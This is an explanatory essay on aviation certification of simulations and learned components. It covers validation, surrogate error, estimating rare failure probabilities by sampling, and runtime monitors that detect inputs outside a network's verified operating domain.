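Suppose the wing skin is really at 2 °C, the simulation predicts 7 °C and the surrogate predicts 6 °C. The surrogate is 1 °C colder than the simulation but 4 °C warmer than the real wing skin. A surrogate that matched the simulation exactly would be 5 °C too warm. Engineers could test either surrogate on another million simulated flights and learn a great deal about its error relative to the simulation, $\hat{f} - f$, without learning anything about the simulation's own error, $f - y$.

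The two errors partly cancel here, but engineers can't count on that. If they know only that the surrogate stays within 1 °C of the simulation and the simulation within 5 °C of the aircraft, the surrogate could differ from the aircraft by as much as 6 °C. The Bombardier anti-icing network avoids the simulation step because its training data came from real flights, which is part of why those 90 data points are so valuable.

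### Solving the equations correctly

EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on certifying the structures of large aeroplanes, uses "verification" more narrowly than most of aviation does. In the memorandum, verification means checking that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly, and validation means finding out how well the results match the real world for the model's intended use.

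Code verification looks for mistakes in the program. Most simulations divide the air or metal into small cells, and as the cells shrink, the result should approach the exact solution at a rate predicted by theory. With a second-order method, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If the exact answer is 100 and a coarse grid gives 108, halving the cell size twice should give about 102 and then 100.5. A program that gives 104 and then 102 is converging too slowly and probably contains an error.

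This check needs an exact solution, which realistic problems rarely have. Developers can instead choose a solution, work out which equations it would satisfy, and have the program solve them. EASA expects developers to do such checks and to supply the evidence on request, although it does not approve simulation programs.

In calculation verification, engineers check the inputs, grid and output of an analysis and estimate the remaining numerical error. They have to do this for every analysis, whereas code verification needs repeating only when the program changes.

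### Comparing the results with measurements

A program can correctly solve equations that do not describe the real structure, so engineers also need measurements. EASA describes a pyramid of tests that starts with small samples of material and moves up through structural details to large components, sometimes ending with the whole aircraft. Engineers compare the simulation with the tests at every level. If they compared only the complete wing, a model with metal that is too stiff and joints that are too flexible might still predict the right amount of bending, because the two errors could cancel out.

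The memorandum says analysts should finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that they can't adjust the predictions to fit. It also recommends repeating tests, because a single result may be an outlier. Predicted deformations are generally acceptable within 5% of the measured values, and predicted stresses and strains within 10%, though EASA does not treat these figures as hard limits.

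If the match is poor, engineers may calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters, but they have to justify how they do it. Flights used for calibration, like those used to train a network, are no longer independent evidence.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction could be from reality, and why. Some uncertainty comes from natural variation. Metal parts differ slightly in stiffness, for example, and engineers can measure this variation and sample from it, running the simulation many times with different values. Other uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Practical airflow simulations approximate turbulence, and nobody knows how likely each possible error in the approximation is, so sampling is much harder to justify. EASA noted in 2020 that applicants normally handle uncertainty with safety factors and conservative assumptions, and that sampling methods were mostly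 still in research.

Engineers can draw one error band around the measurement and another around the prediction. EASA says that people typically regard complete overlap as satisfactory, but that both results could still be wrong. Wide bands also overlap more easily than narrow ones, so an imprecise test and simulation may seem to agree better than precise ones.

### Where the comparison stops being valid

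The validation domain is the range of designs and conditions in which engineers have compared the simulation with measurements. The application domain is the range in which they want to use it. If the application domain lies inside the validation domain, engineers don't need to extrapolate. This is the case when tests cover the most critical loads on a wing and analysis covers the milder ones.

At the other extreme, engineers might want to use a bird-strike model validated on metal structures to analyse a composite structure. Composites break differently, so the engineers would need new tests and probably a changed model. Cases in between are harder. If a manufacturer raises the maximum weight of an approved aircraft, the old model may still be good enough for the higher loads, but deciding whether it is takes engineering judgement. EASA suggests that a fixed threshold could help, such as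 requiring more tests when the predicted strain exceeds 80% of the allowable value. It also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one.

A surrogate makes it harder to see where the simulation has been validated. Simulated flights cost much less than real ones, so engineers can train the surrogate across the entire flight envelope, although measurements may exist for only part of it. An input can then be surrounded by training data and still lie far outside the simulation's validation domain. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data would not flag it, and switching to the high-fidelity model would not help, because nobody has checked that model there.

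### Replacing flight tests with computed results

Certification by analysis replaces some flight or structural tests with computed results while keeping the same level of safety. EASA calls the name somewhat inaccurate because it suggests that testing is no longer needed.

Manufacturers have used airflow simulations to certify large antenna installations since the early 2000s, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025). The FAA and EASA have accepted these simulations as evidence that an aircraft already shown to be free of excessive vibration and buffeting remains so with a radome (the fairing over an antenna) added. This is a favourable case because the aircraft has already flown and the change to it is small.

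Replacing tests of a new design is much harder. *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021), written for NASA, includes the radome as a use case and a plan for developing better uncertainty quantification. Juan Alonso, one of the co-authors, told Aerospace America that in many of the situations a certificate covers, predictions are not accurate enough to replace flight tests and their margin of error is unknown. *The limits of certification by analysis*, a reply to Alonso in the same magazine, argues that results involving complex physics, especially several interacting kinds, are closer to expert opinion than to simulation. That seems too harsh for steady loads on a radome, but it is a fairer description of icing, where airflow, droplets, heat and freezing all affect each other.

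The guidance on credibility mostly asks for reasons and records:

- A recommended practice from the AIAA (2021), the American aerospace engineers' institute, sets six tasks for applicants who want to use modelling to reduce flight testing. Bekemeyer and colleagues report that applicants must justify why the results are adequate for the particular rule despite possible errors, with as much confidence as flight tests would give.
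- The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) requires structural tests unless the applicant has shown that the analysis is reliable.
- In notes for a conference talk, EASA (2026) points to its own guidance on the same rule. Applicants should consider how accurate or conservative the method is and how the structure compares with ones already tested, and they should find the reason for any mismatch between test and analysis.
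- The 2020 memorandum also asks about people. Modern programs make it easy for a beginner to produce plausible but wrong results, so EASA wants evidence of training and experience, along with records of software versions, assumptions and inputs that would let someone reproduce the analysis.

The memorandum is not binding, and Bekemeyer and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA still described it as a proposal in 2025. They have set a shared problem to help develop better methods. Teams must calculate the loads on a radome and its attachments in cruise and at the edges of the flight envelope, and estimate the total uncertainty. They list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask teams to account for ten. These include the error of any surrogate, and the error from assuming that a simulation is as accurate in untested conditions as in tested ones. Results are due in January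 2027.

The organisers do not specify in the problem how much confidence an authority should demand, because they say this needs much more discussion with the authorities. They add that today's certification process contains many unquantified uncertainties, although decades of experience show that it produces safe aircraft. The level of confidence that a simulation has to match has therefore not been measured.

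### A thousand versions of one aircraft

Mukhopadhaya (2022), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases*, tried to calculate the probability that a design would pass a certification test. Flight simulators use a database of the forces and moments on the aircraft at different angles, which normally gives one value for each condition without its uncertainty. Mukhopadhaya replaced these values with Gaussian processes, statistical models that fit a curve through the data and give an uncertainty that usually grows between data points. Each random sample from such a model is a complete curve consistent with the data, and a full set of sampled curves describes one possible version of the aircraft.

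The data came from wind and water tunnels, from detailed airflow simulations, and from AVL, a much simpler program that takes seconds. To combine them, each model learns how to correct the less trusted source:

$$f_{\text{better}}(x) = \rho(x)\,f_{\text{cheaper}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here $\rho$ rescales the lower-fidelity prediction and $\delta$ shifts it. The correction works well if the lower-fidelity source has the right trend, but a wrong trend makes the result worse.

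The test was an FAA manoeuvre in which an aircraft with one engine out has to roll from a 30-degree bank on one side to a 30-degree bank on the other within 11 seconds. Mukhopadhaya ran 1,000 samples through it in a Boeing simulator, using only the tunnel data, and all passed.

The 100% figure depends on several assumptions. Mukhopadhaya didn't have the raw wind tunnel measurements, so he set the uncertainty at 5% of each coefficient's range. The tunnel models were about one-fiftieth of full size, and the analysis treats their results as exactly true of the real aircraft. The simulator ignored sideways displacement and didn't include a pilot reacting to the motion. Mukhopadhaya also had to estimate some engine data.

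The pass criterion was different too. Mukhopadhaya fixed the roll time at 11 seconds and calculated how far the control surfaces would have to move. The margin for roll is

$$\rho_{\text{roll}} = 1 - \frac{\text{largest aileron deflection needed}}{\text{largest deflection available}}$$

An aircraft passes if this margin and similar ones for pitch and yaw are above zero. When Mukhopadhaya shortened the roll to 2.5 seconds, it required 34 degrees of aileron deflection but only 25 were available, so the margin was −0.36.

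The aircraft is modelled on the Bombardier CRJ700, which is already certified, so Mukhopadhaya expected it to pass. The result is a useful sanity check, but a method that passed every design would have given the same result. The thesis also does not compare the simulated roll with a CRJ700 flight test. Even if every assumption were correct, 1,000 passes could not rule out a failure rate of one or two in a thousand.

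To get some failures, Mukhopadhaya made the task harder by reducing the aileron limit from 25 to 15 degrees and the rudder limit from 30 to 20, and by removing the spoilers and flaps. The results then depended heavily on the data.

| Data used | Average roll margin | Samples that failed in roll |
|---|---|---|
| AVL only | 0.23 | 6.0% |
| AVL and detailed airflow simulation | 0.16 | 15.1% |
| Tunnel only | 0.05 | 30.8% |
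| All three sources | 0.01 | 39.2% |
| Tunnel only, reduced data | −0.03 | 55.2% |
| All three, reduced tunnel data | −0.04 | 65.3% |
| All three, tunnel data only at large angles | −0.15 | 96.4% |

Because the aircraft and the manoeuvre are the same in every row, the failure rate measures what the engineers know or believe, not how often such aircraft would fail.

The last row is the most worrying because its average margin is 0.20 below the full tunnel result, more than twice the standard deviation of its own samples (about 0.09). The small spread suggests more certainty than the better data support. AVL's margin is too high because it overestimates how well the control surfaces work. A designer who used AVL to choose an aileron limit with a 95% pass rate would choose 15.3 degrees, but about a quarter of the samples would fail at that limit according to the tunnel data.

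Combining all three sources narrows the uncertainty without new tunnel tests, which Mukhopadhaya considers an advantage. This is true only if AVL predicts the right trend between the tunnel points, and checking that would take new measurements there. The method is still a good way to compare designs early on and to find out which missing data matter most, but it can't yet replace the flight test.

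### Ten thousand flights and a fuel tank

For one rule, on fuel tank flammability, the accepted evidence already consists largely of simulated flights. Fuel vapour in an aircraft's tanks can explode if the temperature is in the right range and there is enough oxygen, so many aircraft have a system that pumps nitrogen-enriched air into the tanks to keep the oxygen low. To certify this system, applicants simulate more than 10,000 randomly varied flights and calculate how much of the time a fleet's tanks would be flammable.

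The physics-based simulation is slow. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, a project of Ghent University and Boeing, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues trained neural networks to replace it. They used three quarters of 12,000 simulated flights for training and the rest for testing. The networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels throughout each flight. A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is in the flammable range while at least one oxygen level is above its limit.

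An earlier network from the same group predicted 109 quantities and ran more than 10,000 times as fast as the simulation. The new networks predict only the 19 that matter here. The ensemble in the last column averages the predictions of several networks.

| | Earlier network | New networks | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable minutes found (recall) | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Flagged minutes that were flammable (precision) | 94.0% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
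| All minutes classified correctly | 99.92% | 99.96% | 99.97% |

The last row is the least informative. The scores imply that only about 0.7% of the minutes were flammable, so a network that never predicted flammability would still be right about 99.3% of the time. The ensemble missed about 1.4% of the flammable minutes.

False alarms and missed minutes partly cancel out in the fleet total. Dividing recall by precision shows that the ensemble overestimates total flammable time by about 1%, which errs on the safe side. The earlier network underestimates it by only 0.3%, although it missed more than 6% of the flammable minutes. If an applicant reported only the fleet total, the two would look almost equally good.

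Heidari and colleagues compared several ways to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. In a deep ensemble, they train many networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions:

$$\text{95\% interval} = \text{mean} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

Quantile regression instead trains one network to predict a low value and another to predict a high one. For the high value, training penalises a prediction that is too low 39 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the true value should exceed the predicted high value only 2.5% of the time. A third method, dropout, switches off random parts of a single network and repeats the prediction 100 times.

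A 95% interval should contain about 95% of the simulation's values. The ensembles gave the most reliable intervals, but adding networks kept helping until there were about 23, and the intervals were sometimes still too narrow. Quantile regression needed less computation but gave wider intervals, and dropout was inconsistent. The ensemble also did well on maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels. When Heidari and colleagues left these flights out of training, the networks' predictions for them differed more, which an engineer could take as a warning to be careful.

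To make the predictions more conservative, engineers can widen the temperature range that counts as flammable and lower the oxygen limit. Suppose the limit is 12% oxygen, and for one minute the surrogate predicts 11.8% when the simulation gives 12.1%. With the original limit, the surrogate would miss this flammable minute. Lowering the limit to 11.5% would catch it but also cause more false alarms elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues do not specify how large the shift should be.

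All of these scores compare the surrogate with the simulation. If the simulation lets too little outside air into the tanks during descent, every network in the ensemble will learn the same mistake, and their predictions will agree. A shift chosen from surrogate errors alone would not cover that mistake. Engineers would need oxygen and temperature measurements from real tanks to find out how much extra margin the simulation needs.

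Building the surrogate also took more simulated flights than the roughly 10,000 the rule requires, so, like the drone surrogate, it saves simulated flights only if it is reused. Engineers could not reuse it unchanged for a redesigned nitrogen system unless the changed features were among its inputs.

### When the measurements are missing

Sometimes nobody can measure the real conditions well enough to judge the simulation. The large supercooled drops of Appendix O can splash when they hit the wing or freeze behind its heated part, so engineers can't assume that a simulation validated for ordinary icing clouds also works for these drops.

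To validate an icing simulation, engineers need to know how much ice formed and what kind of cloud formed it. An error in measuring the cloud becomes an error in the simulation's inputs. If the sources of uncertainty are independent, they combine as

$$u = \sqrt{u_{\text{numerical}}^2 + u_{\text{inputs}}^2 + u_{\text{measurement}}^2}$$

Suppose the simulation predicts 10% more ice than an icing tunnel produces. The numerical uncertainty is 3%, the uncertainty in the measured ice is 5%, and uncertainty about the cloud changes the predicted ice by 15%. The root sum square of these is about 16%, so the simulation's own error could be from −6% to +26%, and engineers can't tell whether it predicts too much ice or too little. If a better probe reduces the 15% to 5%, the combined uncertainty falls to about 8%. The error then lies between about +2% and +18%, which shows that the simulation predicts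 too much ice.

*NASA Tests New Probes To Improve SLD Icing Certification Data* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that NASA's Glenn Research Center completed tests with large supercooled drops in June 2026, using new probes, to help validate tools for certification under Appendix O. The FAA had adopted the appendix almost twelve years earlier.

Flight tests can't easily fill the gap. Such drops are so rare that 500 hours of ordinary flying would produce only about five encounters, and engineers can't control the clouds in which they occur. Engineers can simulate as many encounters as they like and train a surrogate on the results. But if the simulation models splashing incorrectly, every simulated encounter will contain the error, and running more of them will not reveal it.

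## What can tests say about very rare failures?

An applicant has to show that a catastrophic failure condition has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. If engineers run a system under realistic conditions and see no failures, the length of the run limits how low a failure probability they can claim.

### Three divided by the number of trials

If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

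$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

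A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to demonstrate the same limit. The calculation also assumes that test conditions occur as often as they do in service, that nobody changes the system during the test, and that someone notices every failure.

### The argument of Butler and Finelli

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such low probabilities for software. Their example is a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

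Estimates of testing time assume that the software fails with the same small probability on every input, independently of earlier inputs. If the probability changed during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even longer.

A reliability growth model accounts for bugs found and fixed by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extending it. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

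Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. The expected time to the first failure in testing is

$$D = \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

where $R$ is the time per test, $K$ the number of inputs per hour in service, $t$ the length of the flight in hours and $P$ the permitted failure probability per flight. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at 0.1 seconds per test. They set this case aside because real-time systems receive inputs much faster and usually take about as long to test as to run.

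That reason is weaker for small neural networks. A modern graphics processor can run one on a million inputs per second. If the network receives one input per second in service, the test required by the formula would take about 1.1 years on one processor, or four days on 100. But engineers would still need 36 trillion independent, realistic inputs and a way to judge every answer (a test oracle). *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes the same point about software in general. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle now matter more.

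Even a small doubt can outweigh the test result. Suppose simulated flights support a failure rate of one in a billion, and engineers are 99% sure that the simulation is adequate. If it isn't, they think the real rate could be one in 100,000. The average over both possibilities is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 10^{-7}$$

This is 100 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

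### Importance sampling

Most simulated flights are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then correcting for this in the result. If condition $x$ has likelihood $p(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the tests, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

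Suppose one flight in 100,000 meets severe icing. Engineers simulate 10,000 flights, half of them in severe icing, and 100 of the icing flights fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of severe icing divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 100 × 0.00002/10,000, or 1 in 5 million flights. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million flights to produce one failure.

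The estimate's apparent precision comes from the icing data, where 100 failures determine the failure rate to within about 20%. The 5,000 ordinary flights without a failure show only that the rate in ordinary conditions is below 3/5,000, which is 3,000 times the estimate. One failure among those flights would have raised the estimate to about 2 in 10,000. The low estimate is therefore trustworthy only if engineers have other reasons to believe that ordinary flights are safe.

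In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, using a guided search to choose 999 cases. The network missed the runway in 571 of them. They fitted a statistical model to these results, used it to predict failures on a grid of 250,000 points, and weighted each point by its likelihood in service. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%.

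Like the searches described earlier, this one concentrated on failures, so 57% of its cases failed, about 100 times the estimated failure rate. That 57% can't be used to estimate the failure rate without the weights. Ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in 999 cases.

The weights depend on assumptions about real approaches. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. On that assumption, an approach steeper than 5 degrees occurs about once in 32,000 landings. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, it would occur about once in 44. They recommend learning the distribution from flight data and checking the simulator by flying some of the safe cases. In 2023 they reported that their method was supplementing the evidence for FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

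Importance sampling is harder for whole flights because the weights from each time step are multiplied together. If a search makes a disturbance twice as likely at each of 50 steps, a flight with all 50 disturbances has a weight of $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. A few flights with large weights can then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method in which the test distribution depends on the system's current state. On four simulated systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

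### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Suppose engineers want the probability that two aircraft pass within 100 ft of each other. They simulate 1,000 encounters and find that 10% have a miss distance below 2,000 ft. They then make small random changes to those 100 encounters to produce 1,000 new ones that also stay below 2,000 ft, accepting changes in a way that preserves the realistic likelihood of each encounter. If 10% of these fall below 900 ft, the process continues from there:

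$$\underbrace{0.1}_{<2000\text{ ft}} \times \underbrace{0.1}_{<900\text{ ft}} \times \underbrace{0.1}_{<400\text{ ft}} \times \underbrace{0.1}_{<200\text{ ft}} \times \underbrace{0.25}_{<100\text{ ft}} = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

This takes about 5,000 simulations, whereas ordinary sampling would produce one failure per 40,000 simulations on average. Nine steps of 10% would reach a probability of one in a billion with about 9,000 simulations. The result is less certain than it would be if the simulations were independent, because many encounters descend from the same few.

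Subset simulation needs a score that gets worse as a failure approaches. Miss distance often does, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, without a gradual build-up of stress. If a network gives a wrong advisory in one small region and good advice all around it, subset simulation may never reach that region, and its estimate of the failure probability would then be far too low.

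Both methods need a trusted simulator and a realistic distribution of conditions, including how the conditions vary together. Stefani and colleagues cite work that combines subset simulation with vine copulas so that implausible combinations don't distort the estimate.

### From a system target to a miss rate

Aviation has applied numerical failure targets to hardware but not to software. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects that applicants will have to meet such targets for learned components too, and shows how to derive a requirement for a neural network. The example is a system that uses a network to detect No Entry signs in camera images and warns pilots if they taxi towards one.

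A missing warning is a minor failure, with a probability limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The safety analysis divides this limit among the parts of the system and assumes two signs per flight, which allows the learned component to miss 2 signs in 10,000. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the camera must detect the sign from at most 85 m away, and the pilot needs 3 seconds to react. With braking at 6 m/s², this leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection, in which the network processes 12 images.

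The component reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the failure probability is

$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

With $p = 0.124$, this is almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at $p = 0.1$, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten would therefore be good enough for a component that may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000.

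The images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. They show the same sign from nearly the same place within 1.2 seconds, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. Suppose low sun hides 1% of signs in all 12 images, and the network misses 9% of images of the other signs. The network then misses 9.9% of all images, which meets the requirement, but the component misses at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit.

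Pai argues that the requirements satisfy the safety target "by construction" because random errors lie between the best and worst possible behaviour. The low-sun example contradicts this. Pai's stronger reply is that independence is only an assumption for setting the requirements, which engineers must then verify on real, correlated image sequences. One requirement is a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. To confirm it at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss.

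Pai also calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the miss rate per image. Twelve images from one approach would not count as twelve independent images. The requirements also leave out false alarms, which Pai says makes them too optimistic.

The independence assumption matters even more at stricter targets. According to the same formula, a network that misses 2% of images would meet a target of one failure in a billion. Accepting that result would require evidence from whole approaches.

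Test results also apply only to the conditions for which engineers designed the component. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a limit that includes other conditions:

$$P_{\text{unsafe}} \le p\,(1-o) + o - p\,d$$

Here $p$ is the tested failure probability, $o$ the probability of use outside the intended conditions, and $d$ the probability that a monitor detects a failure. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, $o$ at 1 in 10,000 and $d$ at 90%, the limit is about 2 in 10,000. Half of this comes from use outside the intended conditions, so further tests within those conditions would not reduce it.

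### Certifying a black box by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for learned models that requires no access to their weights. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer must then show by sampling that the model's failure probability is below $\delta$. Publishing the limit before the test is sensible because the developer can't adjust it to suit the result.

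For each chosen input, a tool called RoMA creates many randomly disturbed versions and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the bell curve to calculate the probability of a score high enough to count as a failure. Another tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality makes no assumption about the distribution, but its margin is wide:

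$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs needed for a margin of $\delta$ at confidence $1-\alpha$. Levy and Perl use a target of $10^{-9}$ for a car's emergency braking system and say that developers can calculate $n$ in advance, but they don't give the result. At 99% confidence, the numbers are:

| Failure probability | Inputs needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Independent trials needed if none fails |
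|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 billion | 460,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 46 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the tests for the last row would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs per second, and each input also needs its own set of disturbed versions. The bound is feasible for minor failure conditions but far from feasible for catastrophic ones.

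Engineers can avoid some of this work by assuming a normal distribution and extrapolating from the samples. Under that assumption, a value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three away. A distribution with slightly heavier tails can pass a test for normality on a few hundred samples. In Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, for example, the chance of exceeding six standard deviations is about 1 in 38,000 rather than one in a billion.

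Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes. If they mean percentage points, as in their example with language models, that margin is ten million times the aviation target of one in a billion, so the agreement doesn't show whether RoMA is accurate for failures that rare.

The certificate also does not measure the system's failure rate. gRoMA starts only from inputs that the model classifies correctly, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the model misses in the undisturbed image. Its result is also a probability per disturbed image, while the target is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any misclassified image could cause a failure, the target per image would be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness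 and describe the braking example as a proof of concept.

### Adding other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%. Engineers know more about a system than its test results, however, and there is a good case for using that knowledge. A well-understood design or a record of similar successful products can justify more confidence than the test alone.

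The same paper calculates how much such evidence adds. If a development method has produced 20 successful systems out of 20, and engineers had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is 21/22, which leaves a nearly 5% chance that it misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

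In 2011 they added that good practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, and is weak evidence of how often a faulty program fails. Such evidence is useful for a short, simple program that might have no faults. It is much less useful for a network fitted to noisy data, which almost certainly gives some wrong answers, unless engineers can prove that none of those answers breaks a safety requirement.

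Redundancy can make the calculated probability of failure very low. In an example by Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If their failures are not independent, the probability of system failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. To rule out shared failures, engineers would have to test the versions for as long as they would test a single highly reliable program.

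Experiments have found that separately written versions of a program fail on some of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder for every programmer to handle correctly. Networks trained on the same data are likely to share failures too.

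Service history has the advantage of coming from real conditions. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 30 million hours in ten years. If none of them has a failure, the rate is below about one in 10 million per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take the same fleet 1,000 years. This evidence also comes only after people have flown on the aircraft, and it may not apply to a retrained network or to new routes. Rare faults can stay hidden for a long time. In data on large software systems cited by Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

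Some engineers therefore want to drop failure probabilities for software, because they think these encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in some cases but probably not practical in all of them, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

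Designers can also avoid needing such a low failure probability from one component. In 1991, draft British guidance for nuclear plants limited the claim for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 independent, failure-free trials would support that claim for a learned component, which is a realistic number. The rest of the system would then have to make the remaining failures harmless.

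## What protects the aircraft when an input falls outside the verified limits?

Suppose engineers have proved that Airbus's braking network never predicts too short a stopping distance at landing speeds from 110 to 150 knots. At 155 knots the network still predicts a distance, but the proof doesn't cover that prediction. Similarly, a failure rate measured in daylight doesn't apply at dusk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that safety claims hold only for the defined operational design domain (ODD), so something has to detect when the system leaves it. The network can't do this itself, because it computes an output for any input.

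### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors by what they check. They tested one of each kind on a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the stated limits. Here the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with at most 10 degrees of roll. Engineers can verify such rules like ordinary software, but a monitor can check only what its sensors measure. This ODD also required clear daylight, but the data contained no weather record. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change.

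A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each input with the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixels are), and rejected images with an extreme value. If each limit excludes 1% of the training images, the four together reject up to 4% of perfectly ordinary ones. Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for these:

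$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of input values, $\mu$ is the list of their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. Suppose altitude and airspeed have a correlation of 0.9 in the training flights. A flight two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A flight two standard deviations above average in altitude and two below in airspeed has a distance of 8.9.

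The third kind of monitor examines the network's internal values or its output, including any estimate of its own uncertainty. Dario and colleagues include it because a network can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, because a network may be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous input and confident about an unfamiliar one. They found that larger models and more data do not fix this. An uncertainty estimate is still useful for catching doubtful answers to familiar inputs, but it is a poor replacement for the other two monitors.

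### What the two errors cost

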